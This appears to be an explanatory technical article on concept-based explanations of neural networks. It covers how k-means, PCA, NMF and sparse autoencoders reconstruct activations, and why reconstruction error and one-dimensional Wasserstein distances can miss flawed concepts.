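# Testing concept-based explanations of neural networks by the distribution of reconstructed activations

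## How concept extraction rebuilds a network's activations

Concept extraction is a family of techniques for explaining trained neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that a person cannot interpret. Concept-extraction methods rewrite this list as a mixture of recurring patterns that researchers hope people can name, such as a car tyre, a dog's ear or a legal term. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "police van" or "rabbit". Researchers now apply the same techniques to language models.

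An *activation*, *a*, is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for one input, or for one token of text (a word or part of a word). A *concept* is a direction in the space of activations that some method proposes as a unit of explanation, whether or not anyone can name it. If the concepts capture what is in an activation, adding them in the right amounts should reproduce the activation. This sum is the *reconstruction*, *â*, and researchers commonly judge a set of concepts by how close *â* is to *a*.

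### Splitting the network

Any layer divides a network into two parts. The part up to and including the layer is a feature extractor *h*, which turns an input *x* into an activation *a* = *h*(*x*). The part after it is the head *g*, which turns the activation into an output, so the whole network is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). Running *n* inputs through *h* and stacking the activations as rows gives an *n* × *p* matrix *A*, where *p* is the number of values the layer produces for each input.

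The matrix can be large. The second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 2,048 numbers per image, so 16,000 images of one class give a matrix with almost 33 million entries. A row may represent a whole image, a crop, a token, or one position in the grid of locations that an image network keeps until late in its computation.

### One problem, four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods all solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning. The task is to find a *dictionary* *V*, whose *k* columns are the concepts, and a matrix of *codes* *U*, whose rows give the amount of each concept in each activation, such that

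*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ.

For a single activation with codes *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ, this means *â* = *u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u*ₖ*v*ₖ. The methods choose *U* and *V* to minimise ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *A* and *UV*ᵀ. With 25 concepts, about 450,000 codes and dictionary entries replace the 33 million entries above, so some loss is inevitable. The methods differ in the constraint they place on *U* and *V*, which determines what a concept is.

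**K-means** assigns each activation exactly one concept, with a code of 1. Each concept is the centre of a cluster of similar activations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that uses k-means for its clustering step. ACE takes about 50 images of a class, cuts them into segments at three resolutions (roughly textures, parts and whole objects), resizes each segment to the size of a full image and passes it through the network. K-means then groups the resulting activations, and ACE discards segments that are far from their cluster. For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo.

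ACE does not reconstruct activations. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) criticised this in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, calling ACE a "one-way explainer" because users cannot tell how much information is lost with the discarded segments and the distances to the cluster centres. Fel, Boutin and colleagues interpret ACE as a reconstruction method that replaces each activation with its nearest cluster centre. Under this interpretation, the reconstructions always lie near real activations, but an image with both a tyre and a logo can be represented by only one of those concepts.

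In **principal component analysis (PCA)**, each concept is a direction along which the activations vary a great deal. The concepts must be perpendicular to one another and have length 1. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other set of *k* directions gives a smaller total squared error. However, PCA's concepts are harder to interpret. A pattern present in every image of a class, such as the head in pictures of dogs, adds no variation, so PCA can miss it. PCA can also produce negative values at a layer whose activations are never negative, such as one that follows a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a reconstruction is *off-distribution*, meaning that it is unlike anything the network produces on natural inputs.

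**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** allows no negative entries in *U* or *V*, so concepts can add to one another but not cancel out. Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, applies NMF at every position of the image grid, which lets it show where in a picture a concept occurs. They also tried K-means and PCA in the same framework, but NMF's concepts did best in their interpretability tests with human participants. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead factorises the activations of image crops, averaged over positions. The crops come from images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. Plain NMF needs non-negative activations, so for networks with negative ones, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the variants Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF in *Archetypal SAE*.

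**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** limit how many concepts may be active at once, and a small neural network computes the codes. A concept is a sparse feature, something absent from most inputs and present in a few. The dictionary is usually much longer than the activation; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) writes this into the definition. The reason is a hypothesis about how networks store information. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took up the idea of superposition, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and gets away with it because few features are active together. Their SAE computes

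*u* = ReLU(*Ma* + *b*), *â* = *M*ᵀ*u*,

where the rows of *M* are the concepts and *b* is a learned offset. Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² plus a constant times the sum of the codes. That penalty pushes most codes to zero, and fixing each concept's length at 1 stops the training from evading it with longer concepts and smaller codes. If the dictionary is twice the width of the layer, 512 numbers become 1,024 concepts. Other SAEs cap the number of active concepts directly.

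### One activation, with numbers

Suppose a layer produces three numbers, and NMF has found two concepts, *v*₁ = (1, 0, 1) and *v*₂ = (0, 1, 1). A new input gives the activation *a* = (3, 2, 2). CRAFT encodes new inputs by non-negative least squares: it holds the dictionary fixed and looks for the non-negative codes that make ‖*a* − *u*₁*v*₁ − *u*₂*v*₂‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations,

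2*u*₁ + *u*₂ = 5 and *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ = 4,

with the solution *u*₁ = 2, *u*₂ = 1. Both codes are positive, so the constraint changes nothing here. Decoding is a weighted sum: *â* = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). The leftover is *a* − *â* = (1, 1, −1), with a squared length of 3, against 17 for the activation itself. No mixture of these two concepts comes closer.

Other rules treat the same activation differently:

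| Encoding rule | Concepts | Codes | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative least squares | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 1 | (2, 1, 3) | 3 |
| Nearest centre (K-means) | the same | 1 and 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 9 |
| SAE formula above, with *b* = 0 | the same, scaled to length 1 | 3.54 and 2.83 | (2.5, 2, 4.5) | 6.5 |
| Projection on perpendicular directions (PCA without centring) | (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), scaled to length 1 | 3.54 and 1.22 | (2, 1, 3) | 3 |

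The SAE overshoots on the third coordinate because both concepts contain it and the encoder counts it twice. Training would adjust the offsets and directions to reduce such errors.

The two directions in the last row lie in the same plane as the NMF concepts, so they give the same reconstruction, although one of them differs from the NMF concepts and has a negative entry. A test that uses only reconstructions therefore cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The problem also arises outside toy cases. Fel, Lubana and colleagues retrained SAEs on the same data with a different random seed and found that only roughly half the concepts reappeared.

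### Three meanings of faithfulness

Papers in this field use "faithfulness" (or "fidelity") for at least three properties.

*Reconstruction faithfulness* means that the activations rebuilt from the concepts, *â*, are close to the original activations, *a*. *Output faithfulness* means that the network produces nearly the same output from both, so *g*(*â*) is close to *g*(*a*). Zhang and colleagues called this "fidelity" and measured, for instance, how often the predicted label stays the same. In the remaining sense, faithfulness means that the importance scores most methods attach to their concepts rank those concepts by their real effect on the output.

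The worked example shows how the first two can differ. A head that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs 1 for both *a* = (3, 2, 2) and *â* = (2, 1, 3), so the reconstruction error doesn't change the output. Even a much less accurate reconstruction, such as (102, 101, 3), would give 1. But a head that adds the first two coordinates and subtracts the third outputs 3 for *a* and 0 for the same *â*.

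*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output error is at most *L* times the reconstruction error, where both errors are root mean squares over the inputs and *L* bounds how much the head can magnify a difference between two activations. For the head whose output went from 3 to 0, *L* and the reconstruction error are both √3, so the bound is 3, which equals the actual output error. A perfect reconstruction therefore reproduces the outputs exactly, and a good one reproduces them closely when *L* is modest. However, a poor reconstruction can also reproduce the outputs, as (102, 101, 3) shows.

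A concept may be needed to rebuild the activations without being important to the network's output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a "grass" concept in photographs of St Bernards, which may play no part in recognising the dog. Methods therefore score each concept's importance separately. ACE uses TCAV, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when their activations move slightly in the concept's direction. CRAFT multiplies the codes by random factors and uses Sobol indices to measure how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept accounts for, including its interactions with the others.

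In the worked example, with the head that subtracts the second coordinate from the first, deleting *v*₁ moves the output from 1 to −1 and deleting *v*₂ moves it from 1 to 2, so *v*₁ has the larger effect. A score that ranked *v*₂ above *v*₁ by effect size would be wrong, even though the reconstruction and the output would be just as good as before.

Researchers check importance scores by deleting concepts in this way. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define a concept's faithfulness as the change in the output when that concept is perturbed, for example by removing it completely. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps or removes the top-ranked concepts. Predictions from ten shared concepts agreed with those from the full dictionary 62–88% of the time,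 and removing the ten cut the agreement to 26–48%. Both figures measure agreement with predictions from the full dictionary, not from the original activations. Kůr and colleagues point out that scores computed through a reconstruction explain *g*(*â*). Even flawless scores therefore do not account for any disagreement between *g*(*â*) and *g*(*a*).

### Paired and unpaired comparison

Reconstruction faithfulness can be measured in two ways. A *paired* comparison measures the difference between each activation and its own reconstruction, then averages these differences to give a *pointwise error*. An *unpaired* comparison ignores which reconstruction belongs to which activation and measures the distance between the whole collection of activations and the whole collection of reconstructions. When the two collections are close, there is a *distribution match*.

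Suppose a dictionary rebuilds the activation of a dog picture as that of a van picture, and the van's as the dog's. The paired error is large, but the unpaired difference is zero because the original and rebuilt sets contain the same two vectors. An unpaired comparison does, however, directly compare properties of a collection as a whole, such as its spread. K-means, for instance, replaces thousands of different activations with just *k* points.

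The paired error also needs a second measure beside it because all four methods minimise it, alone or with a penalty, so a low value partly confirms that the fitting worked. Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore reported an unpaired distance as well. Both kinds of measure are now in standard tools. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, lists one of each under the same heading, "concept-space faithfulness".

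Neither kind of comparison can show that the extracted concepts are correct. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) demonstrates this for the unpaired kind with an example in which concepts are hidden causes that generate activations. A layer has only two possible activations, each occurring half the time. One model assigns a separate concept to each. In a rival model, concept A occurs three quarters of the time and produces the first activation in two thirds of those cases and the second in the rest, while concept B occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces the second. Both models yield the same distribution of activations, but they disagree about which concept is present when the second activation occurs. The first model always attributes it to the same concept, while in the rival model it is equally likely to have come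 from A or B.

A distribution match could be a stronger test of extracted concepts than a small pointwise error in several senses. Passing it could guarantee a small pointwise error, it could catch failures that the pointwise test misses, or it could better predict whether the head will still give the same outputs. A distance between distributions can be stronger in one of these senses without being stronger in the others.

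## Pointwise reconstruction error and what it hides

A distribution match would have to improve on the pointwise error, which papers report under several names. All versions start from the squared error ‖*a* − *â*‖² and differ mainly in what they divide it by.

### The metrics

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and four inputs give the activations (2, 1), (2, 3), (8, 1) and (8, 3). K-means with two clusters reconstructs the first two as (2, 2) and the other two as (8, 2), so the squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction is 1. The average activation, *m*, is (5, 2). The total variance is the average of ‖*a* − *m*‖² over the four activations *a*. It equals 10, with 9 from the first coordinate and 1 from the second.

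| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | average of ‖*a* − *â*‖² | 1 |
| Relative ℓ2 error | ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖ / ‖*A*‖ | 0.16 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | MSE / total variance | 0.10 |
| Explained variance | 1 − FVU | 0.90 |

The MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to compare between layers or networks. The relative ℓ2 error corrects for scale, but its denominator includes the average activation. Adding 100 to every number in the example's activations and reconstructions leaves the MSE and the FVU unchanged but cuts the relative error from 0.16 to 0.007.

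The FVU compares a method with the trivial one that always returns *m*, which scores exactly 1. A method can do worse than this and score above 1. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and measured an FVU of 0.22. When they fine-tuned the network and applied the same SAE to its new activations, the FVU rose to 1.28.

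Papers also use the same name for different formulas, so scores from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes explained variance from the variance of the error *a* − *â*, which a constant offset does not change. Adding 5 to the second coordinate of every reconstruction in the example would raise the MSE to 26 and the FVU to 2.6, but explained variance under this definition would still be 0.90. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) computes a separate FVU for each activation, using the variance across its coordinates, and averages the results. In the original example, this gives 0.52 instead of 0.10.

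### Why reconstructions have too little spread

The four activations have a total variance of 10, but their reconstructions have a variance of only 9. It is no coincidence that the missing variance equals the MSE.

Suppose that the decoder returns, for each code, the average of all the activations that receive that code. No other decoder gives a smaller squared error for the same codes, and k-means works in exactly this way once it has converged. Write *a* − *m* as (*â* − *m*) + (*a* − *â*), square it and average over all inputs:

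average ‖*a* − *m*‖² = average ‖*â* − *m*‖² + average ‖*a* − *â*‖² + 2 × average (*â* − *m*)·(*a* − *â*).

Among activations with the same code, *â* − *m* is constant and the errors *a* − *â* average to zero. The last term therefore vanishes, which leaves

total variance of *a* = total variance of *â* + MSE.

Tarpey and Flury (*Self-Consistency*, 1996) proved this identity and showed that the reconstructions cannot have more variance than the originals in any direction. Dividing the identity by the total variance shows that explained variance is also the ratio of the reconstructions' variance to the originals', so an explained variance of 90% means that the reconstructions have 90% of the original variance.

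The identity determines how much variance the reconstructions lose, but not the shape of their distribution. Tarpey and Flury approximate a two-dimensional normal distribution, whose total variance is 2, in several ways. Replacing each value with the nearer of two well-chosen points gives an MSE of 1.36 and leaves a variance of 0.64. Moving each value to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1.25 gives an MSE of 0.43 and leaves a variance of 1.57. Neither the pair of points nor the circle closely resembles a normal distribution.

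PCA satisfies the same identity, because each error is perpendicular to *â* − *m* and Pythagoras' theorem applies. SAEs satisfy it only approximately. Their decoders are linear, so they cannot in general return the average activation for every code. A weaker version still holds, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. If no uniform rescaling of the reconstructions would reduce the error, then

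average ‖*â*‖² = average ‖*a*‖² − MSE.

Even an SAE with no bias in scale therefore produces reconstructions that are too short on average, unless its error is zero. To that extent, low error and a matched distribution are competing aims.

The lost variance can be structured. In the k-means example, every error lies along the second coordinate and can be calculated from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a milder form of this in SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces, which an error averaged over all directions does not show.

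### Extra shrinkage in early SAEs

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the codes, lose more spread than the identity requires. Suppose the activation is the single number 1, the only concept has length 1, and the penalty has weight 1. Training then minimises (1 − *u*)² + *u*, where *u* is the code, and setting the derivative to zero gives *u* = 1/2. The SAE therefore reconstructs only half the activation, although *u* = 1 would reconstruct it exactly.

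*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with naming this effect shrinkage. Researchers measure it with a number γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the error. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. In that paper's SAEs for networks that play board games, γ was about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello.

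Rajamanoharan and colleagues largely removed the effect with Gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder selects the active concepts and another sets their strengths. The penalty applies only to the first part, and γ was close to 1. Correcting the sizes of the codes in an ordinary SAE produced only a small part of the improvement, so the penalty had apparently distorted the concept directions too. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the other main replacements: thresholds below which a code becomes zero, and a fixed number of active concepts, as in TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest codes for each activation.

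*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept each SAE's choice of active concepts and re-optimised only their codes. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the codes by nearly a quarter on average. The average code of a TopK SAE did not change.

### One dominant direction

Explained variance weights each direction by its variance, so a single direction can determine the score if it varies enough. This happens in many language models because a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. The model uses these massive activations to steer its attention. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language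 models. The paper calls the variance outside PC1 "content variance".

Let *w*₁ be PC1's share of the total variance. PC1 is perpendicular to everything else, so the squared errors add up:

FVU = *w*₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − *w*₁) × (FVU of the content).

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly; less than 0.3% of their total error lay along it. The first term is then negligible, and

content FVU ≈ FVU × 1/(1 − *w*₁).

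In the k-means example, PC1 is the first coordinate and *w*₁ is 0.9, so the factor is 10. The FVU of 0.10 becomes a content FVU of 1, which is correct, since the reconstructions contain no information about the second coordinate. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, *w*₁ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active concepts on the middle layer of each model and tested them on 200,000 new tokens. Five of their results are:

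| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |

The Qwen SAEs have the highest explained variance in the table but lose the largest share of the content. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs preserve more of the content than those for Llama or Qwen, despite having the lowest explained variance.

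PC1 matters to the network, but a method needn't get credit for rebuilding it, because PC1 can be handled separately. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest and added PC1 back to the reconstruction. On Qwen, this reduced content error by 33.9%. Substituting reconstructions for the original activations still raised the model's prediction loss, but by 44% less than before. Explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, so a researcher watching that score would have seen almost no improvement.

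The effect on published dictionaries depends on how their developers prepared the activations. For Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs, the content FVU was typically about 99 times the total FVU. Without the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, the ratio was about 1.03. For three other released sets (Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2), it was between 1.02 and 1.05. But OpenAI's SAEs normalise each activation before encoding it, and in the original units the ratio for one GPT-2 dictionary was 10.9. The problem also arises in image networks such as DINOv2, where PC1 held 96.2% of the variance in the activations of image patches, and the total FVU was 0.013 while the content FVU was 0.343.

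### Low error with unreliable concepts

PC1 causes a further problem that does not show up in any reconstruction error. Let *v* and *w* be perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE can rebuild 10*v* with the single concept *v*. It can also use the two concepts 0.6*v* + 0.8*w* and 0.6*v* − 0.8*w*, each with a code of 8.33, because the *w* parts cancel. Every perpendicular *w* of length 1 gives the same reconstruction, and training a TopK SAE does not favor the single concept as long as the number of active concepts stays within the limit.

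Separate training runs do reach different solutions. Delisle and Tan ranked the concepts in GPT-2's SAEs by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 concepts picked at random. Deleting one of a cancelling pair leaves the other's *w* part uncancelled, which helps to explain why the top concepts looked so important.

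Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective discourages cancelling pairs, because they need larger codes than a single aligned concept (16.67 in total against 10 in the example above). The penalty raised the share of top-50 concepts that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, but content FVU stayed at 0.139, so reconstruction error did not reflect the improvement.

Reproducible concepts could still be wrong, so a more direct test needs data whose true concepts are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) generated such data by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 concepts and a target of 20 active per activation, matching the data.

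In the simplest setting, every true concept was equally common. Three of the four types reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true concepts:

- BatchTopK, which limits the number of active concepts across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a concept as found if its cosine similarity to a learned one exceeded 0.8.
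- JumpReLU, which uses learned thresholds, and Matryoshka, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy, did about as badly.
- TopK recovered 99.9%. The researchers attribute this to its strict limit for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic setting, where some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9% each, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

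These results are weaker evidence against explained variance than they may seem. The synthetic data contain no noise, so the true concepts in the true amounts would score 1, well above 0.67. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated concepts, the same four types ranked in the same order on explained variance and recovery when 20 concepts were active. TopK led on both, with an explained variance of 0.90 and an average best match of 0.64 between true and learned concepts. Explained variance can evidently help to rank methods on the same data, but a high score does not guarantee good recovery. With 100 active concepts, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with an average best match of only 0.49.

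For real activations, whose true concepts are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had random parts. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial concept directions throughout training. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting point stays at least 0.8. A *frozen encoder* keeps the random directions that determine when each concept is active. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active concepts, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing is how accurately the single best concept predicts properties such as sentiment or topic, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the codes alters one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

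| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder is the most troubling case. The researchers calculate that the probability of any of its 73,728 concepts reaching a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The decoder still explains 78.5% of the variance, and its concepts scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

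Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. That seems right, but in their results explained variance distinguishes trained from frozen SAEs more consistently than the alternatives do. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance every time, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

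### Which failures an unpaired comparison could reveal

An unpaired comparison can reveal a failure only if the failure changes the collection of reconstructions.

Missing spread, L1 shrinkage and a constant offset all make the distribution of reconstructions differ from that of the activations. In the k-means example, the second coordinate takes the values 1 and 3 in the activations but only 2 in the reconstructions. Comparing total variances adds no information in this example, because their difference equals the MSE. Comparing the full distributions could help, since it would also show that a cloud of points had become a pair of points or a circle.

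Whether an unpaired comparison could reveal lost content behind a dominant PC1 depends on the units. The Qwen reconstructions have an MSE of only about 0.04% of the total variance, which would look negligible next to the spread along PC1. PC1's rare, extreme values also cause problems for distances that rely on Gaussian formulas. Removing PC1 first should expose the loss. If the SAE is close to a least-squares fit, the content of its reconstructions will have about a third less variance than the original content. But removing PC1 also fixes the pointwise score, as the content FVU shows, so the unpaired comparison has no special advantage.

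The rare concepts that SAEs missed in the synthetic data are a borderline case. If the reconstructions never contain a rare component, their distribution lacks a small region that the original distribution has. A distance between the two distributions could in principle detect this, but so few activations lie in that region that its absence would hardly affect an average.

Tests based on the distribution of reconstructed activations cannot reliably detect cancelling pairs or wrong directions, because these failures can leave the reconstructions unchanged. Detecting them requires examining the dictionary itself, for instance by comparing training runs or by planting known concepts in the data.

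## The Wasserstein distance and its one-dimensional version

An unpaired comparison requires a measure of how far apart two collections of activations are. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. The mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, when he asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the smallest average distance travelled.

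### Couplings and transport cost

Monge looked for a rule that gives every position in the pile one destination in the ditch. Such a rule does not always exist. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives the example of a pile that sits entirely at 0 and has to fill two equal holes at −1 and 1. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem by allowing sand from one position to go to more than one destination.

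A *coupling* is a plan for such a move. For activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and reconstructions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, it is a table whose entry *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of the total mass that moves from *a*ᵢ to *b*ⱼ. No entry is negative, and every row and every column adds up to 1/*n*, so all the mass leaves the activations and each reconstruction ends up with an equal share. The Wasserstein distance of order *p* comes from the cheapest coupling:

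*W*ₚ = (minimum over all couplings *P* of Σ *P*ᵢⱼ ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ‖ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

Here *p* is the order, and *d* will stand for the number of values in each activation.

When both collections have *n* points of equal weight, at least one optimal coupling moves each point without splitting its weight. The problem is then to find the best one-to-one pairing. Pairing each activation with its own reconstruction is one option, but another pairing may be better, as in the example where the dog's and the van's reconstructions had swapped places.

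The distance is zero only when the two collections are the same, because otherwise some mass would have to move. It also reflects how far apart the points are. Total variation, by contrast, measures only how much mass the two collections don't share, so it equals 1 whenever they have no point in common, whether the gap is 0.001 or 1,000. Since a reconstruction hardly ever matches an activation exactly, total variation would give nearly every method the same score.

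### Order one and dimension one

The "1" in "Wasserstein-1" is the order *p*, the power applied to the distance between points, so order one uses the plain distance. The "1D" in "1D Wasserstein" is the dimension, meaning that each data point is a single number. Order and dimension are independent, so one can compute *W*₁ between distributions of 2,048-number vectors, or *W*₂ between distributions of single numbers. The *wasserstein_distance* function in the Python library SciPy computes *W*₁ for single numbers, and SciPy has a separate function for vectors.

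The order determines how heavily the distance weights rare failures. Suppose 99% of the activations lie at one point and 1% lie at another point 10 units away, and a method reconstructs them all at the first point. Then 1% of the mass must move 10 units, so *W*₁ = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, whereas *W*₂ = √(0.01 × 10²) = 1. *W*₁ is never larger than a Wasserstein distance of higher order. A higher-order distance is more sensitive to a missing rare concept, but also to a few extreme activations.

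Chewi and colleagues give an equivalent description of *W*₁. It is at most ε exactly when, for every function whose value changes no faster than its input, the averages over the activations and the reconstructions differ by at most ε. A small *W*₁ therefore limits how far a smooth head's average output can shift, although individual outputs can still change a great deal.

### Sorting two samples

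For single numbers, finding the best coupling only requires sorting. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 7, 1, 4 and 2 on four inputs, and its reconstructed values on those inputs, in the same order, are 3, 2, 5 and 4.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, sorted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Reconstructions, sorted | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Absolute difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

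The average difference is 4/4, so *W*₁ = 1. In the original pairing, the differences are 4, 1, 1 and 2, which average 2. *W*₂ is the square root of the average squared difference between the sorted values, which is √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

Sorting gives the smallest total distance because swapping the destinations of two crossed paths never increases the total. The original pairing sends 7 to 3 and 2 to 4, a total distance of 6. Swapping the destinations sends 7 to 4 and 2 to 3, which reduces the total to 4. Repeating such swaps until no paths cross produces the sorted pairing.

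Chewi and colleagues prove the result for *W*₁ by counting the mass that must pass each point on the line. Let *F*(*t*) be the fraction of activations at or below *t*, and *G*(*t*) the same fraction for reconstructions. At least |*F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)| of the mass must cross *t*, and the sorted pairing moves no more than that across *t*, so *W*₁ is the area between the two curves. In the example, the curves differ by 1/4 between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 7, so the area is 1.

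The general formula uses quantiles. Write *F*⁻¹(*r*) for the smallest value that has at least a fraction *r* of the sample at or below it. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, give, for every order *p* ≥ 1,

*W*ₚᵖ = ∫₀¹ |*F*⁻¹(*r*) − *G*⁻¹(*r*)|ᵖ d*r*.

The formula also works for samples of different sizes and points of unequal weight. In one of SciPy's examples, the first distribution has three quarters of its mass at 0 and a quarter at 1, and the second has half at each point. A quarter of the mass has to move by 1, so the distance is 0.25.

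Implementations differ in whether they take the final root. In the Python Optimal Transport library, the one-dimensional function in Flamary, Courty and Bonet's *Source code for ot.lp.solver_1d* omits it and returns *W*ₚᵖ. This makes no difference at order one, but at order two the function would return 1.5 for the example above rather than 1.22.

According to *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019), sorting takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations, while solving a general transport problem takes on the order of *n*³ log *n*. For 16,000 activations, ignoring constant factors, the shortcut reduces the work from about 57 trillion operations to about 220,000.

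### Averaging over coordinates

Vectors have no natural sorted order, so the shortcut does not apply to whole activations. A common workaround is to treat each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem:

averaged *W*₁ = (1/*d*) × (*W*₁ on coordinate 1 + … + *W*₁ on coordinate *d*).

The Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, the documentation for a concept-extraction library, describes its one-dimensional Wasserstein function in this way. But Fel and colleagues write their unpaired score as *W*₁ between the distributions of activations and reconstructions, which in standard notation means the full distance between the distributions of these vectors. A reported "*W*₁" can therefore refer to either quantity.

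The two are on different scales. Take the cheapest coupling of the full vectors. Its average movement along any one coordinate is at least that coordinate's own *W*₁, and the movements along all *d* coordinates add up to at most √*d* times the straight-line distance. Hence

averaged *W*₁ ≤ full *W*₁ / √*d*.

With 2,048 coordinates, √*d* is about 45, so an averaged distance of 0.01 implies a full distance of at least 0.45. The averaged distance gives no upper limit on the full distance, because it can be zero even when the full distance is large.

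Suppose a layer produces two numbers and has only two activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which a method rebuilds as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On each coordinate, both the activations and the reconstructions take the values 1 and −1, so the averaged distance is 0. But each activation is at distance 2 from both reconstructions, so the average distance under every coupling is 2, and the full *W*₁ is 2.

The coordinates always have the same sign in the activations but opposite signs in the reconstructions. A head that adds them would output 2 and −2 for the activations but 0 for both reconstructions.

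Larger datasets have the same problem. Shuffling each column of any activation matrix separately keeps every value in its column but moves it to a random row. The averaged distance between the original and the shuffled matrix is 0, although the shuffling destroys the correlations between coordinates.

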